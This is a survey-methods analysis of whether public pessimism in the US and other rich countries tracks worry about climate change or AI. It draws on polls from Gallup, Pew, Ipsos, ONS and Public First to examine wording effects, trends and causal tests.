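# Is public pessimism about the future driven by climate change or by AI? The survey evidence

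## How surveys measure pessimism and rank risks

Pollsters in many rich countries find widespread pessimism about the future, meaning the expectation that things will get worse. People who try to explain it often point to climate change or, more recently, to artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly all the evidence on whether either worry explains the pessimism comes from surveys, and survey answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks. One poll can rank climate change well above AI and another can rank AI higher, even when the same public answers both honestly.

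### One's own life, the country and the world

People who expect their country to decline often expect to do quite well themselves. In the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, around 60% of respondents between late 1995 and mid-2015 expected their own job situation to stay the same and 20% expected it to improve, according to Our World in Data's *Optimism and Pessimism* (2018). Most of the same respondents expected their national economy to stagnate or get worse. Expectations for the country fell around recessions, while expectations for one's own job hardly moved. Similarly, people in most countries think worse of the environment in the nation or the world than of the environment where they live.

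Answers about AI show the same gap. In an October 2026 poll by the research firm Ipsos, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% of Americans called AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% called it that risky for "the average American". The gap is wider for jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a pair of national surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 58% expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years, while 29% worried about losing their own job or hours. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because 30% of the people who answered the second question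 were not working; among those who were, about four in ten were worried. The two figures also come from different months.

The reason for the gap is less settled. Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist whose view Our World in Data summarises, thinks that people seldom consider the state of the nation or the world, so they make up an answer on the spot. Recent events influence that answer, as does the question itself, since being asked can imply that something is wrong. The psychologist Martin Seligman instead attributes the gap to people having some control over their own lives but hardly any over the world. Researchers at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that polls Europeans on this gap, similarly suggest that events outside daily life strike people as too complex to influence.

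Whether people are pessimistic depends on what they are asked about, such as their own life, their country or the world. A worry that explains pessimism about the world may not explain how people see their own prospects.

### Open, list and rating questions

Pollsters have three main ways to ask people which problems concern them. An open question lets people answer in their own words. The standard example, which Gallup has used since the 1930s, is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In a list question, people pick one or more problems from a set of named options. In a rating question, people say separately for each problem how serious it is or how worried they feel about it, so they can rate every problem highly.

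How a survey ranks risks can depend on the question format, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people to rate each problem, and 70 call climate change serious and 60 call AI serious. The pollster then asks the same people to name their top worry, and 10 name climate change, 15 name AI and 75 name living costs. Climate change leads AI in the ratings but trails it in the top worries, even though nobody has changed their mind. At least 30 people must have called both problems serious, since 70 and 60 add up to 130, and the rating question counts those people twice. The top-worry question counts each person once, so it misses any problem that someone considers serious but ranks below another. In this example, fewer people worry about AI than about climate change, but a quarter of those who worry about AI put it first, compared with one in seven for climate change.

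When a survey asks people to rate each risk separately, many risks can score high at once. In the Ipsos poll for ABC News, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65% that it will eliminate many jobs, 62% that people will lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it will increase economic inequality. A reader who saw only one of these figures might mistake that risk for the country's leading fear.

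Open questions measure salience, which is how readily a problem comes to mind, rather than how serious people call it once somebody mentions it. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from 2008. After that year's US presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. The economy was the choice of 35% of those who answered in their own words and 58% of those who heard a list of five issues. While 43% of the open answers named something that was not on the list, only 8% of the people who heard the list did so. A problem left off a list therefore has almost no chance of ranking, and this can keep AI out of the rankings when a list dates from before people worried about it.

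The wording of the options on a list also affects the answers. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", which is one part of it, and 52% chose the war on terrorism while 33% chose domestic policy. The order of the options matters too. People tend to choose the last items they hear on the telephone and the first ones they see online, so careful pollsters shuffle the list for each respondent. Open questions avoid these problems, but Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that people skip them more often.

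### How wording moves the answer

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by a question's phrasing or answer options. The surest way to measure one is to randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question, because the groups then differ only in the version they received.

In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues tested different wordings of Gallup's open question, and they reported the results in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011). They asked one group to name the most important problem facing the country today, and 49% named the economy or unemployment while 1% named global warming or the environment. The environmental share was 7% in a group asked about "the world today" and 14% in a group asked about "the world in the future". They asked the last group for the most serious problem facing the world in the future "if nothing is done ...". In that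 group, 25% named global warming or the environment, more than named any other problem, and 10% named the economy.

A larger online experiment, with 3,486 people and twelve versions of the question, measured the effect of each wording change. Asking about the world instead of the country raised the share of environmental answers by about 10 percentage points, asking about the future instead of today added 6, and including the phrase "if nothing is done to stop it" added 2. Replacing "important" with "serious" had no detectable effect.

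These answers come from Americans in the aftermath of a financial crisis, when the economy was a widespread concern, so the exact numbers will not carry over to 2026. We also can't tell from them whether the same rewording would lead more people to name AI, which is also a worry about the world's future. But a question about the country today will probably still draw answers about money and jobs, and most of the well-known rankings of public worries rest on questions of that kind. Yeager and colleagues added "if nothing is done to stop it" to the longer version to capture problems that people expect society to solve, so someone can name climate change in reply and still be an optimist.

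Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five American surveys about AI from the same year. Besides the Annenberg and Ipsos polls, it covers a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), a May survey by Gallup and Bentley University, published in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and a March telephone survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

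| Survey | What it asked about AI | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned or more excited about its growing use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm or more good in your day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
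| ABC News (Ipsos) | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

When pollsters offer a middle answer, such as "equally concerned and excited", between a third and a half of people choose it, and few choose the positive answer. Without a middle answer, the positive and negative shares both grow, and the positive share seems to grow more. Gallup and Quinnipiac used similar wording, but the positive share was 9% in one poll and 34% in the other, a difference of 25 points, while the negative share differed by 16. Either figure could fairly be reported as the share of Americans who think AI does more good than harm.

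The comparison is not an experiment. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life and Gallup about AI in general; the surveys ran in different months, and one of them by telephone. Nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the missing middle answer alone. What Roser does establish is that the direction survives all of this variety: in each of the five, more people are negative than positive. That is a good reason to trust the sign of a survey result before its size, and to trust a ranking more when it holds across several kinds of question. (Questions about human extinction have further wording effects peculiar to them.)

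Roser also left out every poll that recruits from panels anyone can join, because such samples can give very inaccurate results. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

### Four explanations of the gloom

If a survey finds that most people expect the world to get worse, and that most of them also worry about climate change and AI, at least four explanations fit the results.

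Climate change may drive pessimism by leading people to expect worse lives in a hotter world. AI may drive it through fears about jobs, misuse, or systems that nobody can control. A third explanation is that pessimism comes mainly from prices, politics and war, with the two long-run threats in the background. In Eurobarometer surveys, hopes for the national economy fell around recessions, which gives some initial support to the third explanation, at least for pessimism about the country.

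The remaining account is that pessimism causes worry about particular risks, rather than the reverse. Some people are already pessimistic, perhaps because of temperament, distrust of institutions or the news they follow, and this makes every risk look worse to them. If so, worry about climate change and worry about AI would both correlate with pessimism in any survey, but removing either worry would leave people about as pessimistic as before.

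These accounts can all be partly true, and the mix may differ between countries or between the young and the old, but they lead to different predictions. If climate change or AI drives pessimism, worry about it should track pessimism more closely than other worries do. If pessimism comes first, pessimists should give high ratings to nearly every risk on the questionnaire, including those unrelated to warming or computers. Under the finite pool of worry hypothesis, a new fear pushes out an old one, so AI could alarm people without making them more pessimistic overall.

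### Four tests of a driver

The simplest test is to ask people why they are pessimistic and see whether they mention climate change or AI. Their answers show which worries are salient and what they believe causes their pessimism. However, people are poor judges of what causes their own moods, and if Dolan is right about on-the-spot answers, many will mention whatever was in the news that morning. Pew's guide also warns that people are much more likely to bring up a subject in an open answer if an earlier question has touched on it. Not mentioning AI is also weak evidence that it plays no part, since a worry can make someone more pessimistic without being the first thing they mention.

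If a concern drives pessimism, the two should also rise and fall together over time. This test is better at ruling causes out than at confirming them. If pessimism rose years before people began to worry about AI, then AI did not cause the rise, though it may have kept pessimism high. Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. If this concern drives pessimism, pessimism should have risen in 2023 in particular. But even a match in timing could not separate the effect of AI from that of prices, a war or anything else that happened that year. The test also requires asking the same question at the same point in the questionnaire each time. Pew changed its wording slightly after 2021, when its question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

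Researchers can instead check whether individuals who worry about climate change are more pessimistic than other people. If they aren't, climate worry can hardly explain much of the pessimism. If they are, the cause remains uncertain, because the outlook-first account, in which general pessimism leads to the worry, predicts the same result. Researchers can compare people of similar age, income and politics, and can check whether climate worry still goes with pessimism among people who worry equally about everything else. These comparisons can rule out some other explanations, but they don't show whether the worry causes the pessimism or the reverse. Interviewing the same people again helps more because it shows which came first, though something unmeasured, such as a lost job or a change of news diet, could still cause both. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, four months apart,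 in 2026, but asked about AI and not about their general outlook.

Only an experiment deals with that problem directly. A researcher randomly assigns some people to read about climate change or AI and others to read something neutral, then asks everybody about the future. Any difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the reading. But any grim text might lower people's mood, so a good design also includes a text about an unrelated misfortune. A shift measured minutes after reading also doesn't explain a mood that has lasted for years. Pew produced such a shift in December 2008 just by changing the order of two questions. When interviewers first asked whether people approved of President Bush, 88% then said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% without that question first. People's views of the country can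 hardly have changed in the seconds between the two questions. An experiment can also fail to detect a real cause of pessimism if most people have already heard so much about climate change or AI that one more article adds nothing.

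## How pessimistic people are, and when the mood fell

Only questions that pollsters have repeated for years in much the same words can show whether pessimism rises and falls with a particular worry. Gallup has one about people's own lives, and Pew has several about the country. All of them show a gloomy United States, but when the mood was at its worst depends on the question.

### Life five years from now

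Since 2008, Gallup has asked Americans to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. People say which step they are on now and which they expect to be on in about five years. Gallup counts anyone who answers 8 or higher for the future as an optimist (Sanders 2026, *People really did have a kind of millennial optimism in 2016*).

By that measure, 59.2% of Americans were optimists in 2025, the lowest annual figure so far, according to Gallup's *American Optimism Slumps to Record Low*. The share had been 68% or 69% for many years, according to Scripps News' *Americans less hopeful than ever*, and was still 68.3% in 2020. By 2025 it had fallen 9.1 percentage points, far more than chance could produce in a survey of 22,125 people.

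Most of the fall happened between 2021 and 2023, when the share of optimists went from 67.7% (Salai, 2026) to 61.9% (Angelo, 2026, *It turns out that Joe Biden really did crush Americans’ dreams*). The share recovered slightly in 2024 and then dropped by 3.5 points in 2025.

Gallup counts people as optimists if they expect to be on one of the top three steps, 8 to 10, wherever they stand now. Someone who expects to climb from step 4 to step 7 therefore doesn't count, though someone who expects to slip from step 10 to step 8 does. Gallup translates the fall into 24.5 million fewer optimistic adults, but many of those people may have lowered their expectations only from step 8 to step 7. Nearly six in ten Americans still expect to be on one of the top three steps.

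Americans' ratings of their present lives have fallen since 2021, but much less than their ratings of their future lives. The share who rate their current life highly was 62.1% in 2025, above its low of 59.5% in 2020, Salai reports. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Americans gave their present lives the worst ratings on record and their future lives some of the best. The larger fall in future ratings is a reason, though not a strong one, to take worries about the future, such as climate change and AI, seriously as explanations. People worried only about current expenses such as rent might be expected to lower their ratings of the present at least as much. But people who have watched prices rise for several years may also have stopped believing that life will get easier.

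Other questions about people's own lives give similar results. In Gallup's *Satisfaction With Personal Life*, 90% of Americans were satisfied in January 2020 and 78% in January 2026, although the figure had been about as low in 1992 and 2011. An Economist/YouGov poll in October 2026 found that 48% felt less optimistic about their lives than ten years earlier and 23% felt more optimistic. International Business Times' *Nearly Half of Americans Are Less Optimistic About Their Lives* (2026) notes that the pollsters did not ask why.

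### Prices, presidents and Gallup's explanations

Between 2021 and 2024, optimism fell by about five points among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. In 2025, Donald Trump's first year back in office, it fell by another 7.6 points among Democrats and 1.5 among independents, while Republicans' optimism hardly changed. That was unusual, because when the presidency changes hands, one party's gain usually offsets the other's loss. After Joe Biden took office in 2021, for example, Democrats gained 4.4 points and Republicans lost 5.9.

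Black adults, historically the most optimistic of the three largest ethnic groups, lost the most optimism between 2021 and 2024, but in 2025 the largest drop was among Hispanic adults, from 69.3% to 63.2%.

Gallup attributes the earlier fall mainly to inflation and the later one partly to the change of president. The evidence for inflation is mostly that prices rose by 7.0% in 2021 and 6.5% in 2022, as optimism was falling. Gallup adds that Black adults, who had more trouble affording food, housing and health care, lost the most optimism, and that optimism fell in all parties, as one would expect if the cause was a national problem. Both facts are consistent with inflation, but neither rules out other causes. The evidence for the change of president is stronger because the 2025 drop differed sharply by party. Gallup's research director, Dan Witters, suggested to Sanders that costs, health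 care or immigration policy might explain the drop among Hispanic adults, though this is a judgement rather than a finding.

Gallup had looked for causes in its own data a year earlier, in *Americans' Life Ratings Slump to Five-Year Low* (2025). It used a stricter measure, the share of people who are "thriving", meaning they rate their current life at 7 or higher and their future life at 8 or higher. That share had dropped below 50% after the 2024 election. (Among adults under 30, it was 44% in the latest figures, 20 points lower than in 2010; Chalfant, 2026, *Fewer young Americans are ‘thriving,’ poll finds*.) Two other answers closely related to life ratings had worsened over the same months. The share of people who had not worried about money in the past week fell by seven points, and the share with a leader in their life who made them enthusiastic about the future fell by nearly four.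 Among Democrats, the second figure dropped from 38% to 25%.

This explanation at least rests on what respondents told Gallup. But a lack of enthusiasm for the future is very close to pessimism, so the answer about leaders partly restates the pessimism it should explain. This kind of analysis also can't detect a cause that the questionnaire leaves out. Gallup doesn't suggest climate change or AI as an explanation in either report, and the published figures don't show that it tested them.

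### The future of the country

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,592 Americans in April 2026 and found that 51% were pessimistic about the country's future and 48% were optimistic (*On the Country's 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood*, 2026). Two-thirds expect the country to be more politically divided by 2050. Smaller majorities expect it to be less important in the world (58%), more dangerous to live in (56%) and economically weaker (55%) by then, and 54% expect its system of government to work worse than it does today. Race relations are the only area where more people expect improvement than decline, and the margin is small.

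Some of these expectations have nevertheless improved. Pew had asked three of the questions in both 2018 and 2023, and hopeful answers were lowest in April 2023.

| By 2050, the US will … | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a stronger economy | 38% | 32% | 43% |
| be more important in the world | 31% | 27% | 40% |
| be less politically divided | 26% | 21% | 33% |

So Americans have become more hopeful about their country in 2050 in the same years that Gallup recorded a new low in how they expect their own lives to be in five years. The two results are compatible, since the questions differ in both subject and time horizon, but together they don't fit a single collapse in optimism.

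People give more cheerful answers to general questions about their feelings. In the summer of 2025, 68% of Americans told Pew they felt hopeful when they thought about the future, and 54% said they felt happy. Pew did not specify whose future, and many people probably thought of their own. A few months later, 59% said the country's best years were behind it.

In its longest series, Pew has asked Americans since 1991 whether they are satisfied with the way things are currently going in the country. In January 2026, 29% were satisfied and 69% dissatisfied, and the dissatisfied have outnumbered the satisfied for more than two decades. Satisfaction was lowest in October 2008, during the financial crisis, at 11%, and it fell to 12% in the summer of 2020. Both lows came years before most Americans had thought much about AI.

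The same series shows how strongly politics affects the national mood. Between early October 2024 and early February 2025, when the presidency changed hands, satisfaction rose from 10% to 65% among Republicans and fell from 38% to 12% among Democrats. Nothing about the climate or AI changed enough in those four months to explain such large shifts in opposite directions.

### AI concern and climate worry beside the fall

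The table sets two measures of outlook beside one measure of concern about AI and one of worry about climate change. The AI figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and cover adults of all ages. For climate change, Gallup asks every March how much people personally worry about it, and the table shows those who answer "a great deal". The yearly figures are in Gallup (2025), and the latest is in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

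| Year | Good life expected in five years (Gallup) | Better year expected (Pew Research Center) | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | Great deal of worry about climate change (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 68.3% | 55% | – | 46% |
| 2021 | 67.7% | 67% | 37% | 43% |
| 2022 | – | 61% | 38% | 43% |
| 2023 | 61.9% | 57% | 52% | 39% |
| 2024 | 62.7% | 55% | 51% | 42% |
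| 2025 | 59.2% | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| 2026 | – | 50% | 52% | 44% |

Climate worry moves the wrong way. It drifted down between 2020 and 2023, when optimism about life in five years fell most, and it was lower in 2025, the year of the record low, than in 2020. Earlier years fit no better. The share of people who worried a great deal rose from 32% in 2015 to 46% in 2020, the largest sustained rise of the past two decades, yet in 2020 Americans rated their future lives about as highly as they ever have. (Each reading has a margin of error of about four points, so the small yearly changes mean little, and Gallup changed its wording twice between 1989 and 2015.)

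The party figures are also evidence against climate worry as the cause of the decline. Since 2017, an average of 11% of Republicans have worried a great deal about climate change, compared with 69% of Democrats. Yet optimism fell as much among Republicans as among Democrats between 2021 and 2024. Something else must have made Republicans gloomier, and it may well have affected Democrats too.

One climate measure did worsen along with the general mood. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 62% of Americans told Pew in March 2026 that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points in four years. Among Democrats the rise was 18 points. People can lose hope about a problem without worrying about it more. Democrats also lost the most optimism about their own lives in 2025, but the new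 administration could explain both changes, since it was reversing climate policy in that period and upsetting Democrats in many other ways.

Concern about AI seems to match the fall in optimism better, but only until 2023. It rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, within the period when Gallup's share of optimists fell by almost six points. It has stayed level since then, while optimism dropped again in 2025. The AI question may miss some of the change, because someone who was already more concerned than excited can become far more concerned without changing their answer. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs did rise, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

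The dates further weaken the case that AI is driving pessimism. Pew asks each January whether the coming year will be better than the last, and the share who said yes fell from 67% in 2021 to 57% in 2023. Answers to Pew's question about AI had hardly changed by then. The 67% was probably inflated, since almost any year seemed likely to be better than 2020, but Gallup also describes life ratings as already subdued in 2022.

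The big rise in concern about AI in the autumn of that year presents a similar problem. The share of Americans who were thriving dipped to 48.9% in the third quarter of 2023, just after Pew recorded the rise, but was back at 52.2% a quarter later. Concern about AI did not fade in the same way and was still at 51% in 2024. Gallup suggests that petrol prices may have caused the dip, and a brief rise in prices fits a brief fall in mood better than a lasting change of opinion about AI would.

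### Why matching dates prove little

A correlation measures how closely two series move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always in the same direction). With only four or five years of data, almost any two series that each drift in one direction will appear closely related, so correlations calculated from the table are weak evidence of what makes people gloomy. The correlation between AI concern and optimism about life in five years is −0.86 across the four years for which the table has both figures. The correlation between climate worry and the same optimism is +0.86 across five years, but worrying about climate change is unlikely to make people more optimistic.

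The pandemic, the highest inflation in four decades, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the release of ChatGPT and two changes of president all happened between 2020 and 2025. Anything that rose over the period will seem to track the loss of optimism, even if it did not cause it.

Inflation, Gallup's preferred explanation for the earlier fall, also fits the dates poorly. It had slowed to 2.5% by August 2024, as Angelo notes, but optimism did not return. It is plausible that people were still responding to high prices, even though prices were rising more slowly. But one could similarly argue that the alarm about AI in 2023 took two years to reduce optimism. If we allow delays of any length, the dates rule out very little.

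Rising climate worry cannot have caused the fall in optimism between 2021 and 2023, because climate worry did not rise over that period. The jump in AI concern came too late to have caused the pessimism people already felt in 2022. It may have helped to prevent a recovery, but national averages cannot show whether it did.

### The next generation in other countries

Outside the United States, the most useful long-running survey question is whether today's children will be better or worse off financially than their parents. Pew asks it in many countries. In 2021, a median of 64% across a group of mostly rich countries said "worse off", with France and Japan highest at 77%, according to WTOP's *Majorities in wealthy countries say children will be financially worse off* (2021).

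A year later, a median of 70% across 19 countries expected children to be worse off financially, as Koterbski (2022) reported in *Record percentage of adults around the world say children will be worse*. In 11 of those countries, the pessimistic share was at or near a record. It had risen by 14 points in Australia and 12 in the Netherlands since Pew last asked there, and had climbed steadily in South Korea since 2013, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does the financial future hold for the next generation?* (2022). Koterbski's article appeared in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wave of concern about AI that followed the release did not cause this pessimism.

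Pew asked again in 36 countries in the spring of 2024. A median of 57% expected children to be worse off and 34% expected them to be better off, KFGO reports. This larger group included many poorer and more hopeful countries, so the figures don't show that the mood had improved since 2022. In 15 countries the outlook was worse than before the pandemic. In Germany, for example, the pessimistic share rose from 42% in 2019 to 61%, Pew Research Center found. In Poland, pessimism fell after 2022, although climate change and AI had not become less threatening there. The share of Poles who expected children to be worse off had nearly doubled to 42% by 2022, but it was 31% in 2024, when Pew Research Center found more optimists than pessimists.

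The question is about money, which favours economic explanations. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) asks more broadly how "the state of things in your country" will be for the next generation compared with today. On average, 32% of people in 28 countries expected things to be better. The figure was 6% in France, 8% in Germany and 21% in the United States, where it had fallen by nine points in a year. People could also answer that things would stay about the same, so the rest were not all pessimists. The Bertelsmann Stiftung asked Germans directly, and 52% expected future generations to be worse off (*Germany’s younger generation is more optimistic about the future of society*, 2026).

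The differences between countries are much larger than most of the changes over time. According to Pew Research Center's *Optimism about the future of the economy and views about political reform*, 75% of people in India and 71% in Indonesia expect children to be better off than their parents. Both countries are hotter than France and have less money to protect themselves from a changing climate. If the danger from climate change determined how people see their children's prospects, Indians should be gloomier than the French. Rapid economic growth is a more likely reason for their optimism, especially when the question is about money.

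## Which problems people name or pick from a list

Economic problems also come first when pollsters ask people what is wrong with their country. In 2025 Gallup asked adults in 107 countries, "According to you, what is the most important problem your country is facing currently?" Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that a median of 23% named the economy, 10% work, 8% politics and government, and 7% safety. The environment and climate change together drew 3%, the same as health, social issues such as racism, and the struggle to afford food and shelter. AI does not appear in the results.

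Each person gives only one answer, so a single emergency can hide people's other concerns. In Ukraine, 83% of people named safety and no other problem reached 10%, though Ukrainians surely still care about prices and corruption. Similarly, the 3% who named the environment and climate change are only those who consider it their country's biggest problem at the moment. Far more people worry about it.

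### How Gallup sorted the answers

Gallup grouped people's answers into 12 broad categories, none of them for AI or technology. It probably counted someone who said that AI was taking people's jobs under work, and perhaps counted someone who complained about fake videos under media, a category that less than 1% of people named. Other answers about AI may have fallen outside the 12 categories, but few answers of any kind did in most rich countries. In the typical high-income country, 65% of people named one of the five largest categories and 28% named one of the other seven. The remaining 7% or so named some other problem or said "none" or "don't know".

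The United States and Canada are an exception, with a median of 16% naming a problem outside the 12 categories. Some of these people may well have named AI, but Gallup doesn't list their answers. Gallup finished its interviews in October 2025, so the results don't reflect any later rise in concern.

How problems are grouped also affects their order. If food and shelter count as economic problems, as they do in Gallup's *Economic Anxiety Is a Global Problem*, the economic share rises from 23% to 26%. The change is much larger in Ireland, which has a housing crisis, because 49% there named food and shelter. Even combined in one category, the environment and climate change come to only 3%.

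People name the economy most often, but that does not show that it explains pessimism. Among people whom Gallup counts as thriving, who expect a good life, 30% named an economic problem as their country's main one. Among those with the worst life ratings, whom Gallup calls "suffering", 36% did. The six-point gap is small, considering how different the two groups' lives are.

Distrust has a clearer effect, but only on whether people name politics. Among people who trusted at most one of five national institutions, such as the courts and the military, 15% named politics, compared with 8% of those who trusted four or five. Trust made little difference to whether people named the economy, work or safety. These answers can't show whether a generally gloomy outlook makes every risk seem worse, because even someone who distrusted and feared everything could name only one problem.

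### Three choices from a fixed list

For *What Worries the World* (2026), Ipsos asks about 20,000 adults in 30 countries each month to choose from a list the three topics that worry them most in their own country. In June 2026, crime and violence tied with inflation at 32%, followed by unemployment (29%), poverty and social inequality (29%), and corruption (28%). Because each person chooses three topics, the shares for all topics add up to about 300%, so the top five, at a combined 150%, received about half of all choices.

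Climate change is on the list but was not in the top five, so the average share of people choosing it was no higher than 28%. It was not the leading worry in any of the 30 countries. Inflation led in the United States, healthcare in Poland, and poverty and social inequality in Germany. There is no mention of AI in the June results, and Ipsos provides the full breakdown only on request, so it is unclear whether few people chose AI or it was not an option. Coronavirus was still an option, and 2% of people chose it.

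Answers to this question follow the news closely. Ipsos reported that 27% of Americans chose military conflict in April 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, up 15 points from a month earlier. In Peru, the share choosing climate change rose 13 points between October and November, to 25%. The long-run outlook for the climate can hardly have changed that much in a month, so some recent event probably brought the subject to mind.

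When one topic gains 15 points in a survey that asks people to pick three, the other topics must together lose about 15, even if nobody worries about them any less. The limit on choices would produce these losses even if people could worry about any number of things at once, so the losses don't support the finite pool of worry hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires asking about each worry separately.

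Ipsos also asks the same people whether their country is heading in the right direction, and in June 62% said it was on the wrong track. This mood can change while specific worries stay the same. Brazilians became more confident about their country after the October 2026 presidential election, but concern about crime, corruption, inequality and prices stayed high. Marcia Cavallari of Ipsos in Brazil sees little evidence that the election changed how Brazilians view the country's deeper problems.

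Hungary and France also show that the share of people who choose a worry from a list can be a poor guide to a country's mood. In June, Ipsos found that 67% of Hungarians chose healthcare, a higher share than chose the top worry in any other country. Yet 72% thought Hungary was heading in the right direction. In France, no more than 38% of people chose any one worry, but by November only 6% thought the country was on the right track. A high percentage on a list question may mean only that people agree on what needs fixing.

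The averages across countries may understate concern about jobs and prices. In 14 of the 30 countries, including India and Brazil, the people Ipsos interviews are more urban, educated or affluent than the population as a whole, so they may have less reason to put those problems first.

### As many problems as people like

Britain's Office for National Statistics, or ONS (2026), asks adults which issues are important for the United Kingdom and lets them select any number, so they can select climate change without leaving out another issue. In June 2026, 88% selected the cost of living, 78% the National Health Service (NHS), 70% the economy, 61% crime, 59% immigration, 54% employment, 53% climate change and the environment, and 52% housing. These eight figures add up to 515%, so adults selected at least five issues on average.

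Ipsos surveyed Britain at about the same time with its limit of three choices, and the results look very different.

| Problem | ONS, any number of choices | Ipsos, three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living (ONS) or inflation (Ipsos) | 88% | 33% |
| NHS (ONS) or healthcare (Ipsos) | 78% | 34% |
| Immigration | 59% | 34% |
| Climate change | 53% | 23% or less |

Immigration was 29 points behind the cost of living in the ONS survey but level with it, within the margin of error, in the Ipsos survey. This is probably because fewer people think immigration is important, but those who do are more likely to put it among their top three worries. As a rough measure of this, dividing the second column by the first gives about 58% for immigration, 38% for living costs and at most 43% for climate change. The two surveys used different labels and samples, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, many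 Britons seem to consider climate change important, but fewer put it among their top three worries.

The ONS does not report AI among the issues in this ranking. It asked about AI separately, and 38% of adults said AI has more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024, while 13% said it has more benefits. We can't compare the 38% with the 53% for climate change, because someone may think AI has more risks than benefits without considering it an important issue for the country, and others may consider it very important because of its benefits.

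Worry about AI may still affect the ranking by leading people to select employment. The share of adults who selected it rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, about the highest since the ONS began asking in 2022. Nearly half of adults under 50 also told the ONS that AI could put their job at risk. But the ONS didn't ask people why they selected employment, and a shortage of jobs would raise the figure whether or not AI had caused it.

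### A question about the next five years

The London research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, with AI as one of the options. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists AI alongside inflation, war and climate change among the world's worries. Just over a third of people ranked the development of AI among their top concerns, putting it above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Some of those issues have decided elections, so this is a high ranking for a technology that most people had hardly used four years earlier.

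Among people who feared AI, the most frequently mentioned concerns were lost jobs, humans losing control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many described AI that "takes control". In *People around the world see a winner on AI*, POLITICO journalist Dahlkamp (2026) reported that the leading worries about AI in the United States were misinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) and job losses.

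These fears have little in common except the technology. An office worker who expects AI to replace them next year and a person who fears an uncontrollable machine can both choose "AI development", and their answers count as one concern. If Public First had listed job losses from AI, AI fraud and loss of control separately, each might have ranked below immigration. Climate change can also mean different things, such as floods to one person and higher fuel taxes to another, but AI is newer and people's ideas about it probably vary more.

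Public First also asked whether AI would make society better or worse, and answers differed sharply between rich and developing countries. People in the United States and Canada were the most negative on balance, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the optimism to hopes that AI will bring economic growth and wider opportunities, and notes that fears for office and entry-level jobs are especially strong in rich countries.

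Views of children's financial prospects follow a similar pattern, with Indians hopeful and the French gloomy. Fear of AI could be making people in rich countries gloomier, or people who are already hopeful about the future could also be more hopeful about AI. The second explanation fits the dates better, at least for France, where most people were already gloomy about children's prospects before ChatGPT existed.

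Americans' views of AI have worsened since 2024, when Public First began asking whether it would make society better or worse. That year, 39% said better and 34% said worse. The figures changed little in 2025 (40% and 36%), but by 2026 only 31% said better and 40% said worse. When asked about AI's effect on the next generation, positive answers led by 10 points in 2024, but negative answers led by 4 points in 2026. Dahlkamp reported that people remained more hopeful about their own lives, though the lead for positive answers shrank from 15 points to 5.

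Pew's measure of concern about AI hardly moved between 2025 and 2026, so it may have missed some of this change. Public First's figures make it more plausible that AI is adding to pessimism now. But they don't explain the loss of optimism between 2021 and 2023, since Americans in Public First's poll still expected more good than harm from AI in 2025.

### Why the order changes with the time frame

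For the insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), Ipsos asked 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries to rank 20 risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. Climate change came first in every generation, and AI and big data rose from seventh place in 2025 to second. The 4,345 experts surveyed ranked AI first and climate change second. Climate change had also come first among the public every year since 2018 except 2020, during the pandemic, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025).

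| Survey | Period | First place | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Now | Economy | Joint fifth | No category |
| Ipsos | Now | Crime and inflation | Below fifth | Not reported |
| Public First | Next five years | Not reported | Place not reported | Above immigration |
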